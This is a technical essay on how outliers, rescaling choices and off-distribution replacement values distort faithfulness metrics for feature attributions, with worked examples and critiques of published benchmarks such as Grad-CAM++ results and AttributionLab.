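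de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, tested how the two coefficients behave in practice. They ran simulations with 5 to 1,000 observations, examined the effect of added outliers, and drew repeated samples from three psychological data sets. For normally distributed data, the two coefficients had similar averages, but Spearman's varied more between samples, especially when the correlation was strong. When the data had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were common, Pearson's varied more. Choosing Spearman's could then reduce the standard deviation by about 20%. Doubling the number of observations does somewhat more, since it reduces the standard deviation by about 29%.

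They recommend Spearman's correlation for data with heavy tails or outliers. Their data came from tests and surveys. Whether the advice applies to a faithfulness metric depends on how the model's responses are distributed, which an evaluator can check with a plot.

The Pearson and Spearman coefficients are also biased in very small samples. With five normally distributed observations, a true Pearson correlation of 0.80 has an expected sample value of 0.75, and the corresponding Spearman correlation of 0.79 has an expected sample value of 0.69. This bias affects the faithfulness estimate because it has only one observation per feature, so a table with five columns gives five observations.

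### One input among many

Most evaluations aggregate twice, first over the comparisons for one input and then over all the inputs. Outliers can distort the result at either stage. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.2 on each of nine inputs and loses by 20 on a tenth. The mean difference favours B by 1.82, while the median favours A by 0.2. The standard error of the mean is about 2.0, which is larger than the mean difference, so reporting it would show that B's lead is not reliable.

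Outliers can distort a two-stage summary even if one stage uses a robust statistic. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 inputs with 100 comparisons each, takes the mean for each input, and then takes the median of those means. One extreme comparison can distort an input's mean, so 500 extreme comparisons, each in a different input, can move the median arbitrarily far. That is only 0.5% of the 100,000 comparisons. If the evaluator uses medians at both stages, moving the result that far requires extreme values in about half the comparisons for half the inputs, or 25% of the total.

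### Dividing by a small score

Some evaluators report the drop as a percentage of the original score, so that inputs with high scores do not dominate. This creates outliers when the original score is close to zero. A drop of 0.1 is 2% of a logit of 5, but 1,000% of a logit of 0.01. If the logit is −0.01, the same drop becomes −1,000%.

Suppose 99 inputs have a logit of 5 and one has a logit of 0.01, and removing the features lowers each logit by 0.1. The average percentage drop is 12%, although the drop is 2% on every input but one. If the last logit is −0.01 instead, the average is −8%, which suggests that removing the features raised the score. Dividing the average drop by the average original score gives 2% in both cases, but inputs with high scores then again count for more.

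The predicted class's probability is safer to divide by, because it can't be lower than one divided by the number of classes. That minimum is 0.5 with two classes but only 0.001 with 1,000, so percentages can still become very large when there are many classes.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) dealt with this problem in agents that play video games. For each screen, such an agent estimates the future reward of every action, called the action's q-value. In Pac-Man, the q-values were around 1 in some game states and around 50 in others, so a few states could dominate an average insertion score.

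They compared three ways of handling this, using 28 variants of an occlusion method on 1,000 Pac-Man states, and preferred the one with the lowest standard deviation across states. In the table, x is the score of a partly restored screen, t the score of the original screen, and b the score of the fully covered screen. The advantage measures how much the value of the chosen action exceeds the state's general value.

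| Normalisation | Standard deviation, q-value | Standard deviation, advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 to 10.17 | 0.84 to 1.42 |
| x/t | 1.14 to 2.06 | 1.99 to 3.78 |
| (x − b)/(t − b) | 10.33 to 48.56 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

The last formula did worst, even though it makes every insertion curve start at 0 and end at 1. Huber and colleagues explain that the agent sometimes values the fully covered screen more than the original, which makes t − b negative and turns the curve upside down. If t is 2 and b is 3, a partly restored screen with a score of 5 gets a normalised score of −2. The formula also fails when t and b are close. If t is 2 and b is 1.99, a score of 3 becomes 101.

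Huber and colleagues therefore divided q-values by the original score and left advantages unchanged. The standard deviation is a questionable guide to this choice because it depends on the units. Dividing every score by 10 would also divide the standard deviation by 10, without making any outlier less influential. The table is good evidence against the last formula, but weaker evidence for choosing between the other two.

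Dividing by the original score also left large variation in the results. On the game Breakout, the highest average q-value score was 7.48, with a standard deviation of 9.6. Every normalised curve ends at 1, so some partly covered screens must have received far higher values than the complete screen. In such cases, a high insertion score may depend little on the quality of the attribution.

### A benchmark with 1,000 images

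In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues benchmarked 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, one convolutional network and seven vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. Faithfulness correlation, averaged over 1,000 images, ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all combinations of method and network. The standard deviation between images was much larger, roughly 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that a single image's score is unreliable and that the metric does not separate the methods.

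This spread can occur without any extreme responses. Each correlation used 20 random subsets of pixels instead of the default 100, to save time. With 20 unrelated pairs of values, a Pearson correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, from sampling error alone. A rank correlation would therefore not have helped much, but using 100 subsets would have reduced this error to about 0.10.

The evidence that the metric cannot separate the methods is less clear. A Friedman test, which checks whether the methods keep a consistent order across the eight networks, gave a p-value of 0.57. This supports the claim that faithfulness correlation gives no consistent ranking across networks, but the methods could still differ on individual networks. Nishankar and colleagues also note that every average lies well within the spread of scores for single images. However, an average over 1,000 independent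 images would have a standard error of only 0.007, and some of the averages are about ten standard errors from zero. Either the methods differ on some networks, or the errors on different images are related, perhaps because a fixed random seed produced the same subsets for each image.

They also report that rankings of attribution methods do not transfer well between networks. The rankings on two networks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.35 in a localisation test, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box around the object and does not measure faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate also varied by network. For Grad-CAM, it was 0.229 on the convolutional network and −0.093 on one of the transformers.

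The clearest outliers in the benchmark affect max-sensitivity, which measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Lower values are better. Nishankar and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 100 images.

| Network | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Images where Grad-CAM++ gave a constant map |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 16 |
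| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 12 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 78 |

On EfficientViT-B1, the mean and the median favour opposite methods. One image with a value of about 23,000 accounts for nearly all of the mean of 276, while Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable than Grad-CAM by the median. On ViT-B/16, both summaries favour Grad-CAM. On MaxViT-S, the main problem is that Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images, which neither summary shows.

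### What the repairs cost

Robust summaries usually need more data than the mean when there are no outliers. For normally distributed scores, the median needs about 57% more comparisons than the mean to reach the same precision, while a trimmed mean that drops the highest 10% and lowest 10% of scores needs only about 6% more. When the scores have heavy tails, the mean can be less precise than robust summaries.

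*Spatial Sign Correlation* (2014) studies a robust correlation coefficient that uses only each point's direction from the centre of the data, not its distance. This coefficient is less efficient than Pearson's correlation for normal data but can be more efficient under heavy-tailed distributions. When the two variables have equal spread, its efficiency relative to Pearson's for normal data approaches zero as the correlation approaches −1 or 1. It would therefore be a poor choice for comparing two attributions that are both nearly perfect.

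A trimmed mean is often a good compromise if the evaluator trims more from each end than the likely share of bad values on that side. In the comparison of methods A and B, discarding one value from each end would be enough. When two methods are scored on the same inputs, the evaluator should subtract their scores input by input before trimming, so that both lose the same inputs.

Clipping keeps every value but limits its size, so a value's influence grows up to the limit and stays constant beyond it. The choice of limit can change which method ranks first. With errors limited to 1, method A has a mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for method B. With a limit of 5, A's rises to 0.26, which is higher than B's. It is important to fix the limit in advance, because an evaluator who sets it after seeing the results can choose which method ranks first.

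Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the values. The attribution (1000, 2, 1, 0) has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the true drops of 3, 2, 1 and 0, although it greatly overstates the first feature. The Pearson correlation is 0.78, which reflects this error. Replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's therefore makes faithfulness correlation insensitive to the sizes of attributions, a limitation it then shares with removal curves.

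Reporting the whole distribution avoids these losses. A plot of the scores, or a table with the mean, the median, a high percentile and the number of undefined results, would have shown all the problems with Grad-CAM++. However, a distribution doesn't produce a single winner, which a benchmark usually needs. Researchers can choose one summary in advance for the ranking and publish the distribution beside it.

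### When the extreme response is the main finding

Medians, trimming and clipping all give extreme values less weight, but in an audit these values may deserve the most attention. Suppose method A's error of 10 occurred because the lending model's score fell sharply when the evaluator replaced an applicant's postcode, although A had attributed almost nothing to the postcode. The median would be the same without this comparison, even though the comparison would show that the model relies heavily on where people live and that the explanation does not reveal this.

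*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations that consist of training examples. It warns that removing outliers outright may not always be wise, because they can hold valuable information and help explain similar cases.

Grad-CAM++ is a real example. Nishankar and colleagues trace its instability to a formula that divides by a combination of second and third derivatives. When a network's attention connects every part of the image to every other part, this denominator can come close to zero, which greatly amplifies small numerical errors. If this explanation is right, the extreme values come from a defect in the method, and a user who saw only the median on EfficientViT-B1 would miss it.

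The objection is a good reason not to discard extreme responses, but it doesn't rule out using a robust summary alongside them. An evaluator can examine the most extreme comparisons individually and repeat them with other plausible replacement values. If the score drops sharply whatever value replaces the postcode, the model probably depends on the postcode. If it drops sharply only when the replacement is zero, the zero itself is a more likely cause.

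The right summary statistic also depends on how much harm errors cause. The mean is suitable when harm grows in proportion to the total error, while the median describes a typical comparison. For a medical or lending system, where one badly wrong explanation can do serious harm, the evaluator should also report a high percentile or the largest error.

### Experiments with contaminated data

The most direct way to measure these effects would be to add outliers to an evaluation set and record how much each faithfulness metric changes. A brief search found no study that does this for feature attributions, though some related experiments exist.

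*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) provides the closest evidence, but for explanations based on prototypes rather than feature attributions. Prototypes are typical examples that a model learns and compares new inputs with. The study added noise to 3% of the data points in an artificial time-series data set and recomputed its metrics without retraining the models. Correctness, the share of inputs for which the model makes the same prediction as for the matching prototype, fell by up to 3 percentage points. Confidence, which depends on the average distance between inputs and their nearest prototypes, also fell by up to 3 points. Metrics that compare only the prototypes did not change.

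The study takes these predictable changes as evidence that its metrics work correctly, but small changes were likely with noise of this kind. Correctness is a proportion, so altering 3% of the points can directly lower it by only about 3 percentage points, however extreme they are. Confidence has no such limit because it is the exponential of minus the average distance. If that distance were 0.4, confidence would be 0.67, and moving 3% of the inputs to a distance of 100 would reduce it to 0.03. The small changes therefore show that the added noise was mild and don't establish that the metric is robust.

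In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) used a trimmed mean to average attributions across models, not to score the attributions. They combined SHAP values from 25 models, replaced up to 20 of the models with adversarial ones, and measured how often the order of two features flipped. The flip rate fell from 0.075 to 0.047 with the ordinary mean and to 0.044 with the trimmed mean. Caraker and colleagues attribute this apparent improvement under contamination to the adversarial models breaking ties between correlated features. However, a consistently wrong order also lowers the flip rate, so the experiment shows little about whether trimming protects accuracy.

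*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) tests metrics by checking whether their scores change little under minor perturbations and substantially under disruptive ones. An experiment on outliers would instead change only a small part of the evaluation set. Researchers could start with attributions of known quality, replace 1%, 5% and then 10% of the inputs with extreme ones, and record the percentage at which each metric's ranking of the attributions changes.

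## Extreme attribution scores and the choice of normalisation

Attributions can also contain extreme values. Suppose a method returns (300, 2, 1, 0) for the four-feature model s(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. The 300 is correct if x₁ is 100, because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 300, but it is an error if x₁ is 1, when the correct value is 3. A rule that rescales the vector without querying the model treats both cases alike, so it must be wrong in one of them.

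Extreme attribution scores can be accurate or can be noise, and both kinds occur in practice. Baseline-oriented methods multiply by the input's distance from the replacement value, so an outlier in the input can produce a large and correct attribution. In gradient maps, some of the variation may be noise. *SmoothGrad* tracked the gradient of one pixel while changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the gradient fluctuated strongly even relative to the largest gradient in the map. It suggests that there is no reason to expect smooth gradients from networks whose activation functions have a kink. But it also notes that adversarial attacks exploit the few pixels with very large gradients, so these values can also describe the model accurately.

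### Four ways to rescale a map

Evaluators rescale attributions because methods use different units. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, took absolute values and applied min-max scaling to every map before computing any metric. The four common options are:

- Dividing by the largest absolute value.
- Min-max scaling, (φᵢ − min φ)/(max φ − min φ), which maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1.
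- Percentile capping, which reduces every value above a chosen percentile to that percentile.
- Dividing by the root mean square (RMS), √(Σφⱼ²/n), where n is the number of features.

A percentile means little with four features, so the table uses a fixed cap of 2 on absolute values and then divides by 2.

| Rescaling | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (300, 2, 1, 0) | (3, −2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0) | (1, 0.007, 0.003, 0) | (1, −0.67, 0.33, 0) |
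| Min-max | (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0) | (1, 0.007, 0.003, 0) | (1, 0, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Cap at 2 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | (1, −1, 0.5, 0) |
| RMS | (1.60, 1.07, 0.53, 0) | (2.00, 0.013, 0.007, 0) | (1.60, −1.07, 0.53, 0) |

Dividing by the maximum leaves the second and third features close to zero, although they account for half of the model score when every feature is 1. Min-max scaling has the same problem, and in the last column it also gives 0.4 to the feature the model ignores and 0 to a feature with a strong negative effect. It is undefined for a constant map, such as those Grad-CAM++ produced for many images in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark.

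Dividing by the RMS does no better with four features, but it helps in large maps. Suppose one pixel in a 224-by-224 image has an attribution of 300 and all the others have 1. Dividing by the maximum reduces the others to 0.003, while dividing by the RMS reduces them only to 0.60. The protection is limited, because if that pixel had an attribution of 30,000, dividing by the RMS would still reduce the others to 0.007.

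### Effects on the metrics

The next table shows the two vectors' scores at the usual input, where every feature is 1 and the drops are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The correlation and infidelity come from replacing one feature at a time.

| Attribution | AOPC | Pearson correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, divided by 3 | 4.0 | 1 | 1.56 |
| (300, 2, 1, 0) | 4.0 | 0.78 | 22,052 |
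| The same, divided by 300 | 4.0 | 0.78 | 2.24 |
| The same, capped at 2 | 3.8 or 4.0 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

AOPC uses attributions only to rank features for removal, so it does not change when the highest attribution rises from 3 to 300. Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, PGI, PGU and monotonicity correlation are unaffected for the same reason.

Extreme attribution scores can affect infidelity and the Pearson-based metrics. Dividing the attributions by their maximum greatly reduces the infidelity of the faulty vector, but raises that of the correct one from 0 to 1.56 because the attributions are no longer in the units of the model score. Infidelity therefore requires either the raw attributions or the version of the metric that fits its own scaling factor.

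Faithfulness correlation doesn't change when all the attributions are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same constant. Min-max scaling therefore had no effect on it in Nishankar and colleagues' protocol, but taking absolute values first could have changed it substantially.

### What absolute values destroy

For the earlier model with a negative effect, s(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, the correct attribution (3, −2, 1, 0) has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the drops from removing single features. Taking absolute values of the attribution scores lowers the correlation to 0.37. It can also make a wrong attribution look correct. In the original model, the negated attribution (−3, −2, −1, 0) has a correlation of −1, but taking absolute values turns it into the correct attribution, with a correlation of 1.

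Taking absolute values can also change the removal order. In the model with the negative effect, sorting by signed values gives an AOPC of 2.6, while sorting by absolute values gives 1.6. Losing the signs may partly explain why the average faithfulness correlations in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark were so close to zero, at least for methods with signed attributions. They did not report a comparison without absolute values.

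Absolute values can be reasonable for display. *SmoothGrad* found that they gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. A dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients because brightening it would make it harder to recognise. On handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign is informative and worth keeping.

How an evaluator treats negative values can determine whether a study finds an effect. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compared four normalisation settings on four models. The effect appeared in all four models after setting negative attributions to zero, in three after shifting the lowest score to zero, in two after a softmax and in none without normalisation. Because the study tested how well attributions predict where people look, its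 results do not show that negative values are unfaithful.

### The maximum as an unstable unit

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to dividing each attribution map by its largest absolute value, because that maximum varies too much from sample to sample. They studied a test that replaces the upper layers of a network with random weights and measures how much the attribution map changes. The work that introduced the test had normalised maps this way.

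Their argument starts from the variance of a sample quantile, such as a median or a 99th percentile:

Variance ≈ p(1 − p) / (n × f(q)²)

Here p is the share of values below the quantile q, n is the number of values, and f(q) is the density of the distribution at q. Binder and colleagues don't square the density, but the textbook formula does, which strengthens their argument. Far out in the tail, few values are close to q, so the density is low and the variance is high. The maximum is the extreme case of this, and for normally distributed values it also grows without limit as the sample gets larger.

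The argument assumes that the density falls quickly in the tails, as it does with exponential decay. If attributions were spread evenly between fixed limits, the maximum would be very stable. The formula also applies to a fixed quantile in a large sample, so it is only a rough guide to the maximum. But a direct calculation supports the conclusion. For 50,176 independent, normally distributed values, one for each pixel in a 224-by-224 image, the standard deviation of the maximum is about 7% of its average, compared with 0.3% for the RMS. With very heavy tails, the RMS becomes unstable too, because squaring amplifies extreme values.

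Binder and colleagues instead divide by the RMS, which measures distance from zero, the score that means no contribution. They prefer it to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the average attribution, because that average has no particular meaning for the methods they consider.

Binder and colleagues used the RMS throughout their randomisation experiments and reported no comparison with the maximum, so the practical gain from switching is unknown. As in earlier work, Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, did worse than plain gradients. But when they instead replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The two tests therefore still disagreed about Guided Backpropagation,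 even with the better normaliser.

They also proved that normalisation cannot correct for noise. For two maps A and B, each divided by its RMS, the mean squared difference is

2 − 2E[AB] / √(E[A²] E[B²])

The score is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated maps whose averages are zero. Maps that change more get better scores, so a method that returned new random noise each time would score about 2. In the experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2.

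Binder and colleagues also warn against discarding the signs of attributions. They describe an earlier result in which Integrated Gradients failed the randomisation test on absolute attributions but passed it on signed ones.

### Capping for display and for scoring

An early way to handle extreme values was to cap them at about the 99th percentile, as *SmoothGrad* did for display. Binder and colleagues explain that a rule that works well for display may work poorly for scoring, because a display needs a bounded range and colours that people can tell apart, while a comparison needs a quantity that means the same thing in every map.

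Whether capping helps a score depends on whether the extreme value is an error. If x₁ is 1 and the 300 is an error, capping at 2 raises the Pearson correlation from 0.78 to 0.94. If x₁ is 100 and the 300 is correct, the same cap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.53. It also reduces the sum of the attributions from 303 to 5, so they no longer account for the score.

Capping can harm order-based metrics, which do not need it, because it creates ties. The removal order among the capped features then depends on how the software breaks those ties. In a 224-by-224 image, a 99th-percentile cap affects about 500 pixels. The usual deletion test removes 224 pixels per step, so its first two steps, which often matter most, would remove only tied pixels.

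In a small table, by contrast, the cap may have almost no effect. With linear interpolation, the 99th percentile of (300, 2, 1, 0) is 291, so capping there lowers the largest score only from 300 to 291. An evaluator who caps attributions for scoring should therefore also report the uncapped result and check the capped features by replacing them in the model's input.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

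Some metrics use the sizes of attributions on purpose. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, added a penalty to insertion and deletion for attributions that are out of proportion to the model's response. Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) works as follows for insertion:

1. Restore the features in order of absolute attribution, and rescale the model scores so that they rise from 0 to 1. The result is the model response, MRₖ.
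2. After each step, calculate the share of the total attribution that the restored features hold. This is the density response, DRₖ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ |φᵢ| / Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ |φᵢ|, with the features numbered in the order of restoration.
3. Take the gap between the two, APₖ = |MRₖ − DRₖ|, which is the alignment penalty.
4. Subtract the area under the penalty curve from the area under the model response.

For deletion, the density response runs from 1 down to 0, and the penalty is added because lower scores are better. Walker and colleagues also clip and rescale the penalised curves, but the following example omits both steps.

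| Attribution | Area under model response | Alignment penalty | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.708 | 0 | 0.708 |
| Rival (2, 3, 1, 0) | 0.667 | 0.042 | 0.625 |
| Shifted (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.625 |
| Extreme (300, 2, 1, 0) | 0.708 | 0.163 | 0.545 |
| Negated (−3, −2, −1, 0) | 0.708 | 0 | 0.708 |

MAS detects both the false credit in the shifted attribution and the excessive size of the extreme one. The density response is a share, so a single value has a bounded effect. Raising 300 to a million lowers the score only to 0.542. If x₁ really is 100, the model response rises just as steeply as the density response, so the extreme attribution incurs no penalty. Capping cannot distinguish a justified extreme attribution from an excessive one. However, MAS uses absolute values, so the negated attribution gets a perfect score.

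Walker and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a photograph of a warplane. A noisy version of Integrated Gradients had a slightly larger insertion area than the sharper Guided Backpropagation (0.992 against 0.975). Its penalty was also larger (0.183 against 0.067), so its MAS was lower (0.809 against 0.908).

They then added constants and noise to attributions for 1,000 images from each of two data sets. Adding a constant had no effect on the order-based metrics, as their definitions imply, but it did change MAS. They also tested whether each metric ranks three attribution methods in the same order on different images, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement. These are the ImageNet results:

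| Metric | ResNet101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.479 | 0.128 |
| MAS insertion | 0.634 | 0.491 |
| Deletion | 0.378 | 0.330 |
| MAS deletion | 0.678 | 0.669 |

MAS rankings also changed less than the ordinary ones when Walker and colleagues switched the replacement value, in all 24 comparisons.

These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. The density response depends only on the attribution map, so a method that always produces diffuse maps may receive a similar penalty on every image and with every replacement value. That would make the rankings consistent even if the penalty reflected only the sharpness of the maps. Walker and colleagues increased this risk by choosing methods whose maps look very different.

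Redundant features also cause a problem. For s = max(x₁, x₂) with both features at 1, MAS insertion gives the attribution (1, 0) a score of 0.75 and the equal split (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.50. Before clipping, MAS deletion ranks the equal split above (1, 0), so insertion and deletion results are best reported separately.

### Soft removal for language models

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected words alike. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use each word's attribution to determine how much of the word to remove. A language model represents a word, or part of one, as a list of numbers called an embedding, and their method randomly sets some of those numbers to zero. If aᵢ is a word's attribution on a scale from 0 to 1, each number stays unchanged with probability aᵢ in the sufficiency test and 1 − aᵢ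 in the comprehensiveness test.

Writing x′ for the altered text and s(0) for the model's probability when every embedding is zero, the two metrics are

Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, s(x) − s(x′)) / (s(x) − s(0))

Soft-NC = max(0, s(x) − s(x′)) / (s(x) − s(0))

These simplified forms of the published equations apply when s(x) is higher than s(0). Higher values are better for both. The two equations use different x′ because one test keeps the important words and the other removes them. Neither test requires the evaluator to choose how many words count as the explanation.

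Zhao and Aletras tested the metrics with five attribution methods on four text data sets. They measured how often each metric scored an attribution method's explanation above a random one. The share was 0.529 for Soft-NC, against 0.394 for ordinary comprehensiveness, and 0.462 for Soft-NS, against 0.349 for ordinary sufficiency. The soft metrics clearly improve on the ordinary ones, but choosing between the two explanations at random would give 0.5. *ReAGent* (2024) later used the same metrics for models that generate text.

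### Correcting for the amount of text retained

In January 2026, Huang and Chan's *Grad-ELLM* identified a bias in these metrics. The average attribution determines how much of the text remains, so methods with different averages are tested on different amounts of text. Normalisation sets those averages. Dividing (3, 2, 1, 0) by its maximum keeps half of the features on average, while dividing (300, 2, 1, 0) by its maximum keeps only about a quarter.

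Huang and Chan therefore raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ^α = π

They compute the metrics for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The corrected metrics are called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. In the four-feature model, with each feature either kept or set to 0, a target of 0.5 has this effect:

| Attribution on a 0-to-1 scale | Share kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NS at π = 0.5 |
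|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0) | 50% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Extreme (1, 0.007, 0.003, 0) | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Uniform (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without the correction, the uniform attribution has the best score although it contains no information about which features matter. Its Soft-NC is also 0.90, because the comprehensiveness test removes almost everything. This may explain an example in Zhao and Aletras's paper, in which Integrated Gradients gave all the words in a news article similar attributions. The Soft-NC was 0.997 and the Soft-NS was 0.962, as one would expect if nearly every attribution were close to 1.

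The correction also discards much of the information about the size of attributions that the soft metrics were meant to use. At π = 0.5, the extreme attribution does almost as well as the correct one, and squaring every attribution would not change the corrected score. Raising 0 to a power leaves it at 0, so a map in which half the words have an attribution of 0 cannot reach a target above 0.5 unless the evaluator first adjusts the zeros.

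Huang and Chan measured the original bias on film reviews with the language model Llama. Random attributions kept 80 words or word pieces on average, compared with 18 to 21 for four gradient-based methods. Random attributions also had a higher Soft-NS, at 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089. After the correction, they had the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both main language models tested, as they should.

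The correction worked less well for π-Soft-NC, where random attributions still outscored several established methods on average. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models, but for each data set and model they had chosen the number of network layers that performed best. This gave Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

One data set also skewed the averages. On one of the two models, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 for π-Soft-NC, ahead of DeepLIFT at 0.887. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on the BoolQ question-answering data and between 0.315 and 0.797 on the other four data sets. A ratio above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the model's output more than setting every embedding to zero. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average would be 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention weights (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552).

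## When the metric creates inputs the model has never seen

Huang and Chan's ratio on the BoolQ texts may be above 1 because the removed words mattered that much, or because the model reacted to the gaps they left. Every metric that removes features has this ambiguity.

### The objection, premise by premise

The case against removal tests rests on three premises:

1. Replacing features creates off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph with grey holes or a patient with a blood pressure of zero.
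2. The model's score on such an input can change for reasons unrelated to the information that the replaced features carried.
3. The metric records only the total change in the score, so it cannot separate these reasons.

If all three hold, the score may drop when a feature doesn't matter or stay steady when it does.

A small change to the four-feature model shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose x₄ was always 1 or 2 in the training data. The network ignores the difference between these values but happens to subtract 5 from the score when x₄ is 0:

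s(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 5 × [x₄ = 0]

The bracket is 1 when x₄ is 0 and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the score is still 6. With a replacement value of 0, the correct order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ gives the removal curve 6, 3, 1, 0, −5 and an AOPC of 5.0. Moving x₄ to the front gives 6, 1, −2, −4, −5 and an AOPC of 6.8. The order that starts with x₄ gets the better AOPC, even though x₄ made no difference to any training input.

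The drop of 5 is still a fact about the network, and a user would want to know about it if clerks sometimes enter 0 when x₄ is unknown. The objection therefore applies only when the explanation is meant to cover the kind of input the model normally receives. In that case, agreement between an attribution method and a metric doesn't show that the attributions are right. SHAP with an all-zero reference returns (3, 2, 1, 5) for this network, and these attributions predict every score drop perfectly because the method and the metric use the same unfamiliar value.

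Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, provide the best-known evidence for the second premise. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task remained. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity contributed to the drop, but it does not show how much, because the new network may use the remaining pixels in ways the original never did.

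Scores on unfamiliar inputs can also be too high. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which a classifier of handwritten digits assigned 91% confidence to an image of pure noise.

### A controlled test: AttributionLab

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested the objection on a network whose correct attributions they knew. They set the weights by hand because a trained network may solve a task without using the features researchers planted. To show this, they trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly but used only the objects at the edge.

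In the main experiment, the hand-built network identifies which of four colours is most common in an image. It detects each colour, counts its pixels and converts the counts into probabilities. All pixels of the most common colour should therefore receive the same positive attribution, all pixels of the other three colours should receive the same negative attribution, and background pixels should receive zero.

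The background is a very dark grey (RGB values of 20). Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour other than the four targets and this grey, and connected them at random to the part that counts pixels. They call the result the "unseen data effect". The metrics then replaced pixels with pure black, a common default. Black looks almost the same as the background to a person, but it makes this network's output unpredictable.

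They ranked eight attribution methods by how well each one found the pixels of the winning colour, and compared this ranking with those from three faithfulness metrics. The table gives the Spearman correlations:

| Metric | Without the unseen data effect | With the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Agreement fell for all three metrics. It fell most for Insertion, probably because that metric starts from an entirely black image. The exact figures are uncertain, because the ranks printed in the paper's appendix for the condition with the effect imply correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, which would make the drop larger than in the table.

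The experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs can ruin a metric's ranking, but not how often they do, because Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly the network would react to them. Even without this effect, Insertion agreed only moderately with the correct ranking, so unfamiliar inputs are not its only problem.

Using the wrong shade of black as the reference also made the attribution methods less accurate. Integrated Gradients failed the paper's accuracy threshold with a black reference but passed it with the true background colour.

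### Replacement values the model knows

The simplest fix is to choose a better replacement value. In the example, replacing x₄ with 2 instead of 0 leaves the score at 6, as it should. In AttributionLab, the dark grey background would work the same way. Real data rarely have such a neutral value, so evaluators look for realistic values instead.

Evaluators can replace a removed feature's value with one drawn at random from the data set, but the new value may not fit with the others. A table of patients could end up with a pregnant man or a two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. A generative model can instead produce a replacement that fits the remaining features. Qiu and colleagues object that an image filled in this way may look plausible without belonging to the original distribution, and that generating it takes a lot of computation.

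A more realistic replacement can also put back more of the removed information. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, a perfect filling model can restore x₁ exactly from x₂, and the score stays at 6 even though x₁ has the largest weight.

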